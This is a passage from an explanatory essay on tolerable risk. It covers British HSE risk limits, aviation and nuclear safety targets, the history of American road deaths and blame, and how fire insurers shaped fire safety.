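| British service workers, 1999/2000 | 1 in 388,565 | 2.6 | Counted |
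| Broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Chosen by HSE |
| Gas accidents, Great Britain, 1994–99 | 1 in 1,510,000 | 0.7 | Counted |

American road deaths per resident are slightly above HSE's limit for the public. HSE set that limit for risks that work activities impose on other people, not for roads, where most of the people who die are road users and many chose to drive. But the comparison shows that an upper limit works only if someone can enforce it. A regulator can refuse a licence to a chemical plant that breaks the limit, but no official could close the American road network until it complied. Compliance would also change little, because deaths would have to fall by only about 7 percent, to roughly 34,200 a year. Under HSE's framework, the ALARP duty would keep up the pressure for lower speeds or safer junctions.

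Gas is the opposite case. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death for people in Great Britain from gas fires, gas explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning was below the broadly acceptable level. People still worried, particularly about landlords who endangered their tenants, many of them young, by skipping simple safety checks to save money. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity about annual checks.

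The worry was reasonable even by HSE's own numbers, because the average doesn't show who was at risk. Suppose half of the deaths had occurred among the 2 percent of people with the most negligent landlords. Their risk would have been 25 times the average, or about 1 in 60,000 a year. That is well inside the tolerable region, where landlords have to do whatever is reasonably practicable, and a safety check is cheap enough to qualify easily.

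The canoeing case is harder to explain with numbers. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. At ministers' request, the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, consulted the public on licensing companies that run such activities. The Commission noted in its consultation paper that the historic risk of death was low, and that governments normally reserve licensing for work that could endanger many people, such as making explosives or running nuclear installations. Respondents still wanted licences, and the scheme began in April 1996.

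HSE later estimated that canoeing caused one death per 750,000 outings. A child on a single trip would run a risk close to 1 in a million, but someone who went 30 times a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 25,000. This rough estimate assumes that 100,000 white-water canoeists each make 30 outings a year, and it covers the years after the Lyme Bay deaths.

HSE explains the licences by saying that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures. It calls reactions like this "societal concerns". They can arise when a hazard threatens children, inspires dread, or could kill many people at once, and when an accident could destroy trust in the authorities. HSE says these concerns often matter far more than the limits on individual risk in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

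That is candid, but it makes the risk estimates less important. If public concern can override a low risk, the framework allows the government either to license canoeing centres or to leave them alone, so nobody could have used it to predict the outcome. HSE would reply that risk estimates should inform decisions, not dictate them. In this case a public consultation settled the matter, which is closer to Fischhoff's idea of consent than any calculation. But four deaths in one accident prompted the government to act, and that trigger had little to do with the size of the risk.

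### One failure in a billion flight hours

European and American certification guidance for large airliners limits each catastrophic failure condition to an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure condition is a fault, or a combination of faults, that would be expected to kill many of the people on board, usually by destroying the aircraft.

The figure comes from a short calculation:

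1. Records of earlier airliners showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours.
3. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share, which gives one per billion hours.

Regulators therefore started from the accident record and aimed for new designs to do no worse, without asking passengers what risk they would accept. The figure of 100 conditions was a convenience, and the European guidance calls it arbitrary. It let engineers judge one system before they had analysed all the others. If a design had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, system failures would cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended.

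At the intended total of one accident per 10 million hours, a passenger on a ten-hour flight would have about a 1 in a million chance of dying from a system failure, assuming nobody survives. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 12,500. By HSE's standards, the pilot's risk is in the tolerable region, and the passenger's risk from that one flight equals the most that is broadly acceptable for a whole year.

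No manufacturer could confirm by test flying that an aircraft meets the limit. By the rule of three, it would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure, or more than 340,000 years in the air for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate the limit allows.

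The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two systems fail independently. If one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the pair will fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as the engineers' search for shared causes, and a clean record over the first few million hours would be almost no evidence that it is correct.

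### Do limits set performance or record it?

HSE's upper limits mostly do not determine how safe industries are. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk in farming, forestry and fishing, the most dangerous group of industries in HSE's comparison, was about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. Industry averages can conceal a few very dangerous jobs, but the gap is large, and HSE says that the limits "rarely bite". The bans that HSE gives as examples of intolerable risk also suggest that the limits had little influence. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 and raw-lead pottery glazes even earlier, both before HSE published any limits. In those cases the authorities concluded that nobody could control the danger reliably.

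A limit might still discourage companies from proposing very dangerous plants, an effect that accident figures cannot show. Evidence for or against this would be hard to find.

Limits have more influence, and can do more damage, when engineers have to show before anything is built that a design will meet them. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe mistakes they have seen as safety consultants to hazardous industries. Many companies estimate how often an accident would get past each safeguard, then use a risk target to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown system needs to be. If the target is too lenient, the plant is unsafe, and if it is too strict, the company pays for equipment it does not need.

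One person's risk does not depend on how many others share it, yet some engineers reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for each of ten people must be 1 in a million. Engineers also confuse the risk from one accident scenario with an individual's total risk. Suppose 20 different accidents at a site could kill the same neighbour, and the company allows each one the full public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The neighbour's total risk could then be 1 in 500 a year, twenty times the limit. The aviation regulators avoided this error by dividing their total among 100 conditions. Stanley and colleagues rely mainly on their own experience, so they can show that these mistakes happen but not how common they are.

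The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) converts HSE's limits into doses of radiation, measured in millisieverts. The standard model assumes that each millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. A risk of 1 in a million therefore corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, which the regulator adopted as its objective for anyone living near a nuclear site. People in Britain receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year on average, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

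*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* reports that regulators lowered their dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm per dose had barely changed. Officially, the objective is only the dose below which inspectors should not spend more time on a safety case, and operators must still reduce doses further if that is reasonably practicable. The review found that operators and regulators treat the objective as a target. It describes a proposed reactor whose designers added expensive air filters to cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

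The taskforce called the 0.02 millisievert objective overly conservative, partly because it is far below natural exposure. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since nobody chose the natural dose and no company profits from it. The cost argument is stronger. The model linking dose to harm is uncertain at such low doses, and the money spent on removing the last fraction of a millisievert could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

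The taskforce also argued that ministers, not regulators, should define tolerable risk for nuclear power, because the definition depends on how society values the benefits. The UK government agreed to appoint an expert panel to clarify the terms by June 2026, without changing HSE's framework or the legal dose limits. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object that the wider reform plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper alternatives. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

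## How road deaths came to be tolerated

HSE published a tolerable level of risk for nuclear power stations, but officials never did so for cars. People argued instead about whose fault the deaths were, and the usual answer changed several times over the twentieth century. The answer determines who has to change. If drivers are at fault when a pedestrian dies, the obvious remedy is slower cars, but if pedestrians are at fault, the remedy is to keep them off the road, and drivers can carry on as before. People also tolerate a harm more easily when they think the victims brought it on themselves.

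### When drivers took the blame

Around 1920 most Americans in cities blamed drivers for road deaths. In *Street Rivals* (2007), the historian Peter Norton reconstructs the dispute from newspapers, trade journals and court rulings. City people saw the street as a public space where anyone could walk, sell goods or play, as long as they did not obstruct or endanger others. Cars broke that rule on a large scale. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists about 200,000 road deaths from 1920 to 1929. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

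Courts mostly sided with pedestrians. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries made the car owner pay regardless of the facts, and an Illinois judge struck down a city's rule that pedestrians had to use crosswalks or cross at right angles. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton quotes a New York traffic judge who said that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all." Newspapers routinely blamed drivers. Safety parades had floats showing cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the street.

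Lawmakers tried to hold cars to the speed of horses. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 miles per hour. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so some people called for governors, devices that stop a car from going above a set speed. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would cut the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's car businesses ran a large and well-funded campaign against it, and in November 1923 voters rejected it by seven to one.

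This was probably the closest American voters have come to choosing a level of road harm, but they were voting on a speed, and nobody gave them an estimate of how many deaths the speed governors would prevent.

### Making the pedestrian responsible

Norton argues that the Cincinnati campaign frightened the industry into changing what people thought streets were for. The industry's supporters, who called themselves "motordom", already had a useful insult in "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The word had been in print since at least 1909, but many people found it offensive, and in 1915 the *New York Times* protested when the police commissioner applied it to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block.

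City safety campaigns made "jaywalking" an ordinary word, using ridicule as factory owners had before them. When new compensation laws made employers responsible for accidents at work, safety posters shifted some of the responsibility back to workers by mocking a clumsy character named Otto Nobetter, who injured himself every week. In the city campaigns, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking, and at a New York parade, a slow Ford Model T repeatedly ran into a clown playing a jaywalker.

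The industry also set out to change the accident figures. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the big manufacturers except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for recording accidents. It used the completed forms to decide who had been at fault, then sent the newspapers statistics to publish. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York's traffic court, had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. He suspected the industry's influence and remarked that accident figures depended on the statistician's viewpoint.

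Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law. A commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to write a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. At first, instead of fining offenders, the police mostly whistled at them so that a crowd would watch them return to the kerb. Other cities copied the code, and by 1930 most people accepted, whether or not they liked it, that streets were mainly for cars. Road deaths in the United States rose from 17,870 in 1923 to 31,204 in 1930.

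### How far other historians agree

Norton's main claim, that organised interest groups rather than the technology decided how Americans would use cars, has held up well. A reviewer in the history journal *Isis* found it convincing, in a review reprinted on the blog Automobile and American Life (2009). Clay McShane and Peter Baldwin had earlier found similar conflicts between drivers and pedestrians in New York and in Hartford, Connecticut. Road safety specialists also use Norton's later work. *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, adopts his division of the century into four periods, each with its own view of who was responsible.

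Historians differ more about what the public wanted. John Rae wrote of Americans' love affair with the car, and Scott Bottles concluded from the history of Los Angeles that the public had chosen driving over mass transit. Both wrote before Norton, but some of his own evidence supports them. He says that a democratic majority did not choose the change, yet Cincinnati voters rejected speed governors for cars by seven to one, a margin that is hard to attribute entirely to advertising. Registered vehicles nearly tripled, from 9.2 million in 1920 to 26.7 million in 1929, so more and more voters had their own reasons to want fast streets. Norton concedes that the *Los Angeles Times*, which carried a lot of car advertising, may only have reflected its readers' sympathies.

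Kansas City arrested jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, so the car industry did not start the policing of pedestrians on its own in the 1920s. Norton has strong evidence about who organised the later campaign but weaker evidence about how much difference it made, because there was no similar city without a campaign for comparison.

Americans of the 1920s minded the deaths, and they responded with low speed limits, parades and lawsuits. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns historians against calling them unusually tolerant just because they did not respond as later generations would have.

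### Blame reaches the manufacturers

For the next forty years, safety officials relied on what they called the three Es: engineering, education and enforcement. They built better roads, taught people to be careful and punished those who were careless. But deaths rose from 36,285 in 1961 to 50,894 in 1966, and the death rate per mile, which had been falling for decades, rose too.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to make crashes more survivable but spent their money on styling, and that blaming drivers drew attention away from bad design. His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car that he said could go out of control in a turn. Its maker, General Motors, hired private detectives to investigate him, and the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Six years later, government tests found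 the Corvair no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars, but by then Nader had won the broader argument about car design.

In September 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which directed the federal government to set standards for new vehicles and required manufacturers to certify that their cars met them. The Act was meant to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury, but Congress did not specify how many deaths would be reasonable.

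*Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes the 1960s debate as one between "crash avoidance" and "crashworthiness". Supporters of crashworthiness wanted cars that would protect people even after someone had behaved irresponsibly. A steering column that collapses on impact protects a careless driver as well as a careful one, so engineers could reduce deaths without first settling who was at fault.

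The reform still left out some causes of crashes. In *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact*, Schmitt (2015) reports that the sociologist Itai Vardi criticized the usual explanations of crashes for ignoring street design and the lack of other ways to travel. Vardi thinks Nader's campaign reinforced this neglect by concentrating on the car.

### How much the standards contributed

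The table gives FHWA's figures for selected years.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2012 | 33,782 | 1.14 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The early rates are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, for example, puts the 1923 figure at 18.65. But the rate has clearly fallen a great deal. At FHWA's 1923 rate, Americans' driving in 2024 would have killed about 690,000 people.

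The road death rate fell by about 3.1 percent a year between 1923 and 1966, before any federal vehicle standards, and by about 3.4 percent a year between 1966 and 2012. The long-term trend therefore barely changed after the 1966 act. The standards may still have reduced deaths, because the earlier improvement might have run out without them, and the rate had been rising since 1961.

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane estimates their effect more directly, by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after manufacturers added a device. Suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers would die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut the risk by 12.1 percent, which leaves 879 deaths. Seat belts cut the remaining risk by 42 percent, leaving 510, and airbags cut it by another 25.3 percent, leaving 381. Kahane works backwards from the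 deaths that happened to estimate how many would have happened without the devices.

By this method, vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. Adding those 27,621 deaths to the actual toll raises the 2012 rate from 1.14 to about 2.07 deaths per 100 million miles. The technology therefore nearly halved the rate, but even without it the rate would have been about 62 percent lower than in 1966. Better roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care, none of which Kahane's model includes, probably account for much of that decline. The model also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less protective cars.

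NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer, larger estimate, crediting the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. That overstates the effect of regulation, because manufacturers installed some of the equipment voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the net benefits to the federal requirements rather than to voluntary installation.

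They also estimate that the equipment cost $38 billion in 2019, including the extra fuel needed to carry its weight. That is less than $1 million for each death prevented, even ignoring the injuries prevented, and less than a tenth of the EPA's value of a statistical life. Some of the equipment may have been poor value, but if safety was that cheap on average, the death rate of the 1960s was not the settled balance of risk and benefit that Starr thought he could infer from the record.

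### Seat belts and drunk driving

Much of the equipment worked only if people used it. Seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the lives saved in 2012, more than half the total. Many cars had belts by the late 1960s, but the largest gain came between 1984 and 1988, when the number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 to about 11,300. Kahane attributes this gain to new state laws that required people to wear belts.

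Those laws came late to the United States. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing belts compulsory in 1970, fourteen years before New York became the first American state to do so. Waters, Macnabb and Brown, in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, compare the United States with Canada, Australia and Europe, and stress how much culture and politics have shaped belt use. Before New York passed its law, federal regulators had tried a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most cars of the 1974 model year had it. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974. Like the Cincinnati governor, the device would have worked without anyone having to catch and punish offenders, and it was unpopular for much the same reason.

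Blame made people less tolerant of drunk driving. Many Americans had treated it as a common lapse that sometimes ended in bad luck. In 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The group campaigned for tougher penalties and brought victims' families to speak to legislators and reporters. By 1988 every state had set its drinking age at 21, because Congress had threatened to withhold highway money from those that did not. NHTSA estimates that crashes involving a driver over today's alcohol limit of 0.08 accounted for about 48 percent of road deaths in 1982 and 30 percent in 2024.

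Blaming jaywalkers had made road deaths easier to accept, but blame gives the public a reason to demand change when it falls on people who endanger others and can easily stop. Jaywalkers mostly risked their own lives, and the people who blamed them were often drivers. A drunk driver, however, can kill other people and could have taken a taxi.

The same distinction may explain why belt laws met more resistance. *Highway madness!*, a doctoral thesis on postwar traffic safety, describes working-class white men who saw compulsory safety measures as an attack on their freedom to decide how safe to be. That argument is stronger against belt laws than against drunk-driving laws, because belts mainly protect the wearer.

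### Sweden's zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament rejected the idea of a tolerable number of road deaths by adopting Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Road users still have to follow the rules, but the people who design and run the system, such as road authorities and vehicle makers, bear the final responsibility. If road users keep making the same mistakes, the designers have to change the system.

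Engineers following this approach start from the force that a human body can survive. Most pedestrians survive being hit by a car at 30 kilometres per hour (19 miles per hour), so that is the highest speed the approach allows where cars and pedestrians mix. Where traffic has to go faster, engineers separate it. On many rural roads Sweden has put a cable barrier between the two directions. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across the road is still at fault, but hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry.

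Unlike HSE's ALARP rule, Vision Zero in principle sets no point at which a further precaution costs too much to require. In practice, officials still make trade-offs, such as choosing which roads get barriers first within a budget and allowing 120 kilometres per hour on some Swedish motorways. A goal of zero can make those trade-offs harder to see.

Swedish politicians have also set interim targets. The first was to cut road deaths to 270 by 2007, half the 1996 level, but about 470 people died that year. The next was 220 deaths by 2020, which Sweden met with 204, though that was a pandemic year. In 2024, 213 people died.

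Most rich countries now have targets of this kind. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that most countries in its road safety group have adopted targets in line with the United Nations goal of halving road deaths between 2021 and 2030, but that only seven are on course. The United States adopted zero as a long-term goal in 2022. These governments chose how fast the number of deaths should fall from its existing level. No American public body chose the rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles in 1966 or 1.10 in 2025. Legislators and officials chose speed limits, vehicle standards and penalties, and voters sometimes overruled them, but nobody added up the expected deaths and approved the total.

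### Similar cars, different death rates

If the technology determined the number of deaths, countries with similar cars would have similar death rates. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, publishes road deaths and distance driven for 14 countries. The table shows deaths per mile, calculated from these data, for 11 of them, with the American figure from FHWA. The other three, Finland, Iceland and Slovenia, have rates between 0.50 and 0.57.

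| Country | Road deaths, 2024 | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 87 | 0.31 |
| Sweden | 213 | 0.41 |
| United Kingdom | 1,671 | 0.50 |
| Germany | 2,770 | 0.61 |
| Netherlands | 675 | 0.79 |
| France | 3,193 | 0.85 |
| New Zealand | 292 | 0.94 |
| Israel | 439 | 1.05 |
| South Korea | 2,521 | 1.18 |
| United States | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| Czechia | 494 | 1.26 |
| Hungary | 500 | 1.58 |

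The British rate is slightly too high because it includes deaths in Northern Ireland but not the distance driven there. American roads had nearly three times as many deaths per mile driven as Swedish roads. At Sweden's rate, about 13,600 people would have died on American roads in 2024, about 25,600 fewer than did.

The gap is wider per resident. The European Transport Safety Council's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026) gives 19 deaths per million people in both Sweden and Norway in 2025, and an average of 43 for the European Union. The American figure was 107. South Korea had almost the same death rate per mile as the United States in 2024, but Zipper (2026), in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*, notes that Americans were more than twice as likely as South Koreans to die in a crash because they drive so much more. How far people have to drive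 depends on where towns put homes, shops and railways, which Vardi complained was missing from explanations that consider only the car and its driver.

The technological explanation has some support, since Americans drive larger vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links a rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs. But governments can tax or regulate vehicle size. Long distances on rural roads may also explain part of the American rate, although Norway and Sweden have large, sparsely populated areas too, along with ice and long winter nights.

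Sudden changes within one country are better evidence, because cars and roads barely change from one year to the next. During an oil shortage, Congress passed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel, and it took effect in 1974. Road deaths fell by about 9,000 that year, and the rate per 100 million miles dropped from 4.20 to 3.60, while Americans drove only 2.5 percent less. The limit doesn't explain the whole drop, since the shortage and the recession also changed who was driving and when. Congress repealed the limit in 1995, and the death rate kept falling, though more slowly than in the 1980s. In 2020, Americans drove 11 percent less during the pandemic, but the rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34.

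Between 2014 and 2024, road deaths rose by about 20 percent in the United States and fell by 11.8 percent across the other countries for which the International Transport Forum has validated data. In Science Norway's *How did the USA go from being a pioneer in road safety*, the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik says the high American rate has many possible explanations. The most recent US figures are better. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the full-year figure may be a little higher, as it was in 2025. Even 1.02 is about two and a half times Sweden's rate for 2024.

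## Insurance and technical standards for fire and electricity

Fire insurers come close to approving an expected amount of harm each year, which nobody does for a country's road deaths. Because they pay for the losses, they have to estimate how many of the buildings they cover will burn, charge enough to replace them, and decide which owners to turn away. But fire policies cover buildings and goods, so it is not obvious that insurers' calculations ever determined how many people would die.

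### What makes a harm insurable

An insurer can price a harm if it has records of past losses, the losses are independent of one another, and it can check whether customers take precautions.

An insurer with few records can easily charge far too little or far too much. If 1 building in 500 burns down each year, an insurer that watched 1,000 such buildings for a year would see two fires on average, but it would have about a 14 percent chance of seeing none and a 5 percent chance of seeing five or more.

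An insurer can cover its claims in a bad year more easily when fires are independent of one another. Suppose it insures 10,000 houses worth $100,000 each, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a year. It can expect 20 fires and $2 million in claims, or $200 per house. If the fires are independent, there will rarely be more than 30, so a premium of $400 per house would cover the claims in almost any year. Now suppose all the houses are wooden and stand in one city, where a single fire destroys all of them once in 500 years. The average loss is still $200 per house per year, but in the year of the fire the insurer owes $1 billion and has collected only $4 million in premiums.

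People with insurance have less reason to take precautions, a problem that insurers call moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by making the price, or the cover itself, depend on something an inspector can see. If sprinklers cut the expected loss on a house from $200 a year to $50, the insurer can take up to $150 off the premium, and the owner gains by installing them if they cost less per year than the discount. This doesn't work for habits an inspector can't see, such as smoking in bed.

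Fire insurers give discounts only for measures that reduce the losses their policies cover. They would give no discount for a wider staircase that helps people escape but doesn't protect the building.

### Fires that ruined the insurers

Fire losses in nineteenth-century American cities were not independent, because one fire could destroy many insured buildings. Dalit Baranoff's *Fire Insurance in the United States* (2008) describes how most early companies insured buildings in their own city, until a fire in New York's business district bankrupted 23 of the 26 local fire insurers in 1835. Companies then spread their policies across many cities, but competition kept premiums close to the cost of claims in an ordinary year. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers operating there, and policyholders recovered only about 40 percent of what the companies owed them. A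 fire in Boston a year later bankrupted another 32 companies.

Insurers responded by trying to agree on higher prices. Seventy-five of them had formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866 to set uniform rates, but its members had given up by 1870, and a second attempt after the Boston fire also failed. Local boards of insurance agents succeeded in the 1880s. Their higher rates included the long-term cost of rare disasters. The boards also inspected buildings, and some used schedules that raised the premium for defects, such as missing fire doors, and lowered it for improvements.

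Customers disliked paying cartel prices, and by 1906 nineteen states had outlawed joint pricing, with limited effect. But insurers paid about 90 percent of what they owed after the fires in Baltimore in 1904 and San Francisco in 1906. States then began to accept joint pricing under public supervision, and from 1914 the National Board pooled the whole industry's loss records.

Cooperation made city fires bearable before it made them rare, but it did not make insuring against them profitable. Crawford and Goh (2025) report in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* that the insurance industry lost nearly $80 million on its underwriting between 1860 and 1907.

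### The factory mutuals

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer. According to FM's *Our history*, an account by the company that grew out of his venture, the insurer turned him down. Allen and other New England mill owners then set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It covered only well-protected factories and returned unused premiums. Ordinary insurers can make money even when fires are frequent by charging higher premiums, but members of a mutual keep the savings when there are fewer fires.

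Edward Atkinson, president of a Boston mutual insurer, described the system in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). As a young man he had asked the president of a prosperous Boston company, which the Boston fire later wrecked, whether it would insure cotton mills. The president refused to insure them against fire, but offered to insure them "to burn up at a very low rate".

When Atkinson took over the mutual in 1878, it had no classification of risks and inspected mills about once a year. He cancelled the policies of mills that could not reach a proper standard, started quarterly inspections, and sorted past losses into ten classes. Losses had taken more than 60 percent of premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another. The company raised rates and demanded more protection where losses were high.

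The records also showed causes that nobody had thought important. Broken lanterns had started many fires, and Atkinson could not find a safe lantern in use, so the company spent five years developing one with a manufacturer. Several mill roofs had burned because rats built nests out of oily waste, which can catch fire by itself. Mixing mineral oil into the lubricants mostly solved that problem.

Atkinson's largest step was to make automatic sprinklers a condition of insurance, over the objections of some colleagues. The work was more than half complete after ten years and finished after twenty. In fifty years his company never had to ask its members for extra money to cover losses.

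Some of that success came from choosing customers, since the owner of a mill that failed inspection had to find another insurer or go without. But the mutuals also changed the lanterns, oil and ceilings of mills they already covered. Atkinson thought the system unsafe for crowded city districts, where a careful owner may have a dangerous neighbour.

Atkinson's history is almost entirely about property. He mentions the 1860 collapse and fire at the Pemberton Mill in Massachusetts because the insurers disputed how much they owed, but he leaves out the dozens of workers who died. The insurers eventually paid the value of the property "after the fall and before the fire."

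### Codes for buildings and for people

The National Board applied the mutuals' idea to whole cities. It published a model building code in 1905, which many municipalities adopted, and sent engineers to inspect 55 large cities. Crawford and Goh report that within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of those cities had spent a total of $5 million on fire defences. City governments chose and paid for these improvements, but the insurers had written the standard and could charge more in cities that ignored it.

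Insurers and architects at first aimed to protect buildings. Wermiel, in *The Development of Fireproof Construction*, explains that "fireproof" meant a structure would not feed a fire or let it spread between floors. The contents could still burn and kill the people inside. McSwain (2000), reviewing her book *The Fireproof Building*, describes two fires that showed the difference between protecting a building and protecting its occupants. The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago had fireproof floors, roofs and partitions when it burned in 1903, killing about 600 people. It had no exit signs, and flames reached the fire escapes. In 1911 the Triangle Shirtwaist Company's building in New York survived a fire that killed 146 garment workers. Several doors opened inward, and one may have been locked.

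City governments responded with new rules on exits. The insurers had little financial reason to demand them, because both buildings had performed much as designed. In these cases the public acted after a disaster, as British ministers did after the canoeing deaths at Lyme Bay, and in response to a harm that insurers had not priced.

Knowles's *The Disaster Experts* traces how insurance inspectors, engineers and public officials became the authorities on such risks. They made many of the decisions that now determine fire risk, and few of these decisions came before voters.

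### How far fire deaths fell, and why

The table shows three series. The U.S. Fire Administration counts more kinds of death than the others, so its figures are higher. In 2021, for example, it reports 13.0 deaths per million people, and Schaenman and Sondik report 11.3.

| Year | US fire deaths per million people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 91 | Babrauskas (fitted curve) |
| 1977 | 34 | Schaenman and Sondik |
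| 2000 | 14.8 | U.S. Fire Administration |
| 2011 | 9.6 | Schaenman and Sondik |
| 2015 | 10.5 | U.S. Fire Administration |
| 2018 | 10.4 | Babrauskas (fitted curve) |
| 2023 | 13.1 | U.S. Fire Administration |

Babrauskas (2020), in *Fire Safety*, attributes the long decline in fire deaths to central heating, building codes, education, better fire departments and medical care, smoke detectors, sprinklers and less smoking. He says statistics cannot separate these causes and that he is relying on professional experience. He does not list insurers, although they promoted two of the items on his list.

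The U.S. fire death rate fell by about 1.5 percent a year from 1913 to 1977 and by about 3.7 percent a year from 1977 to 2011. The faster decline began as cheap smoke alarms reached the market. Fewer than a tenth of American homes had one in the mid-1970s, and most did ten years later. Schaenman and Sondik, in *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed*, put alarms first among the programmes that probably helped, which also include sprinkler requirements, safer heaters and public education. They also credit the fall in smoking.

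The effect of alarms is hard to measure from deaths per fire. Alarms should lower that rate by helping people escape, but they also let people put out small fires before anyone calls the fire department, which removes the mildest fires from the count and raises the death rate for the rest. The National Safety Council reports 8.9 deaths per 1,000 home fires in 2024, up from 7.1 in 1980, so this increase doesn't show that alarms failed.

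Deaths in fires started by smoking materials fell from 1,820 in 1980 to about 620 a year in 2016 to 2020, according to Insurify's *House Fire Statistics*, which draws on official and industry data. That drop of 1,200 is about 40 percent of the fall in all fire deaths over that period. Part of it came from self-extinguishing cigarettes, which have bands of thicker paper that cut off air to the ember when nobody is drawing on it. New York was the first state to require them, in 2004, and every other state had followed by 2011. But the laws came late in the period, and Americans were giving up smoking throughout it, so the new cigarettes probably account for less than half of the drop.

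Sprinklers control 97 percent of the fires in which they operate, according to the trade publication TheBigRedGuide's summary of a National Fire Protection Association report. Only about 5 percent of American homes have them.

Fire deaths reached a low around 2011 and 2012 and then rose, although nobody had decided that the earlier level was too strict. The National Safety Council's figure for 2024 is 3,920, 37 percent above 2012. Schaenman and Sondik suspect that fire departments have slackened their prevention work, but they say the causes are poorly understood.

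Crawford and Goh credit insurers' early work with much of the drop in home fires, from more than 750,000 in 1980 to about 350,000 in 2023. That claim is hard to support because the National Board's code was already 75 years old in 1980. Most of the drop needs a more recent explanation, such as the decline in smoking.

### Electricity: the insurers' laboratory

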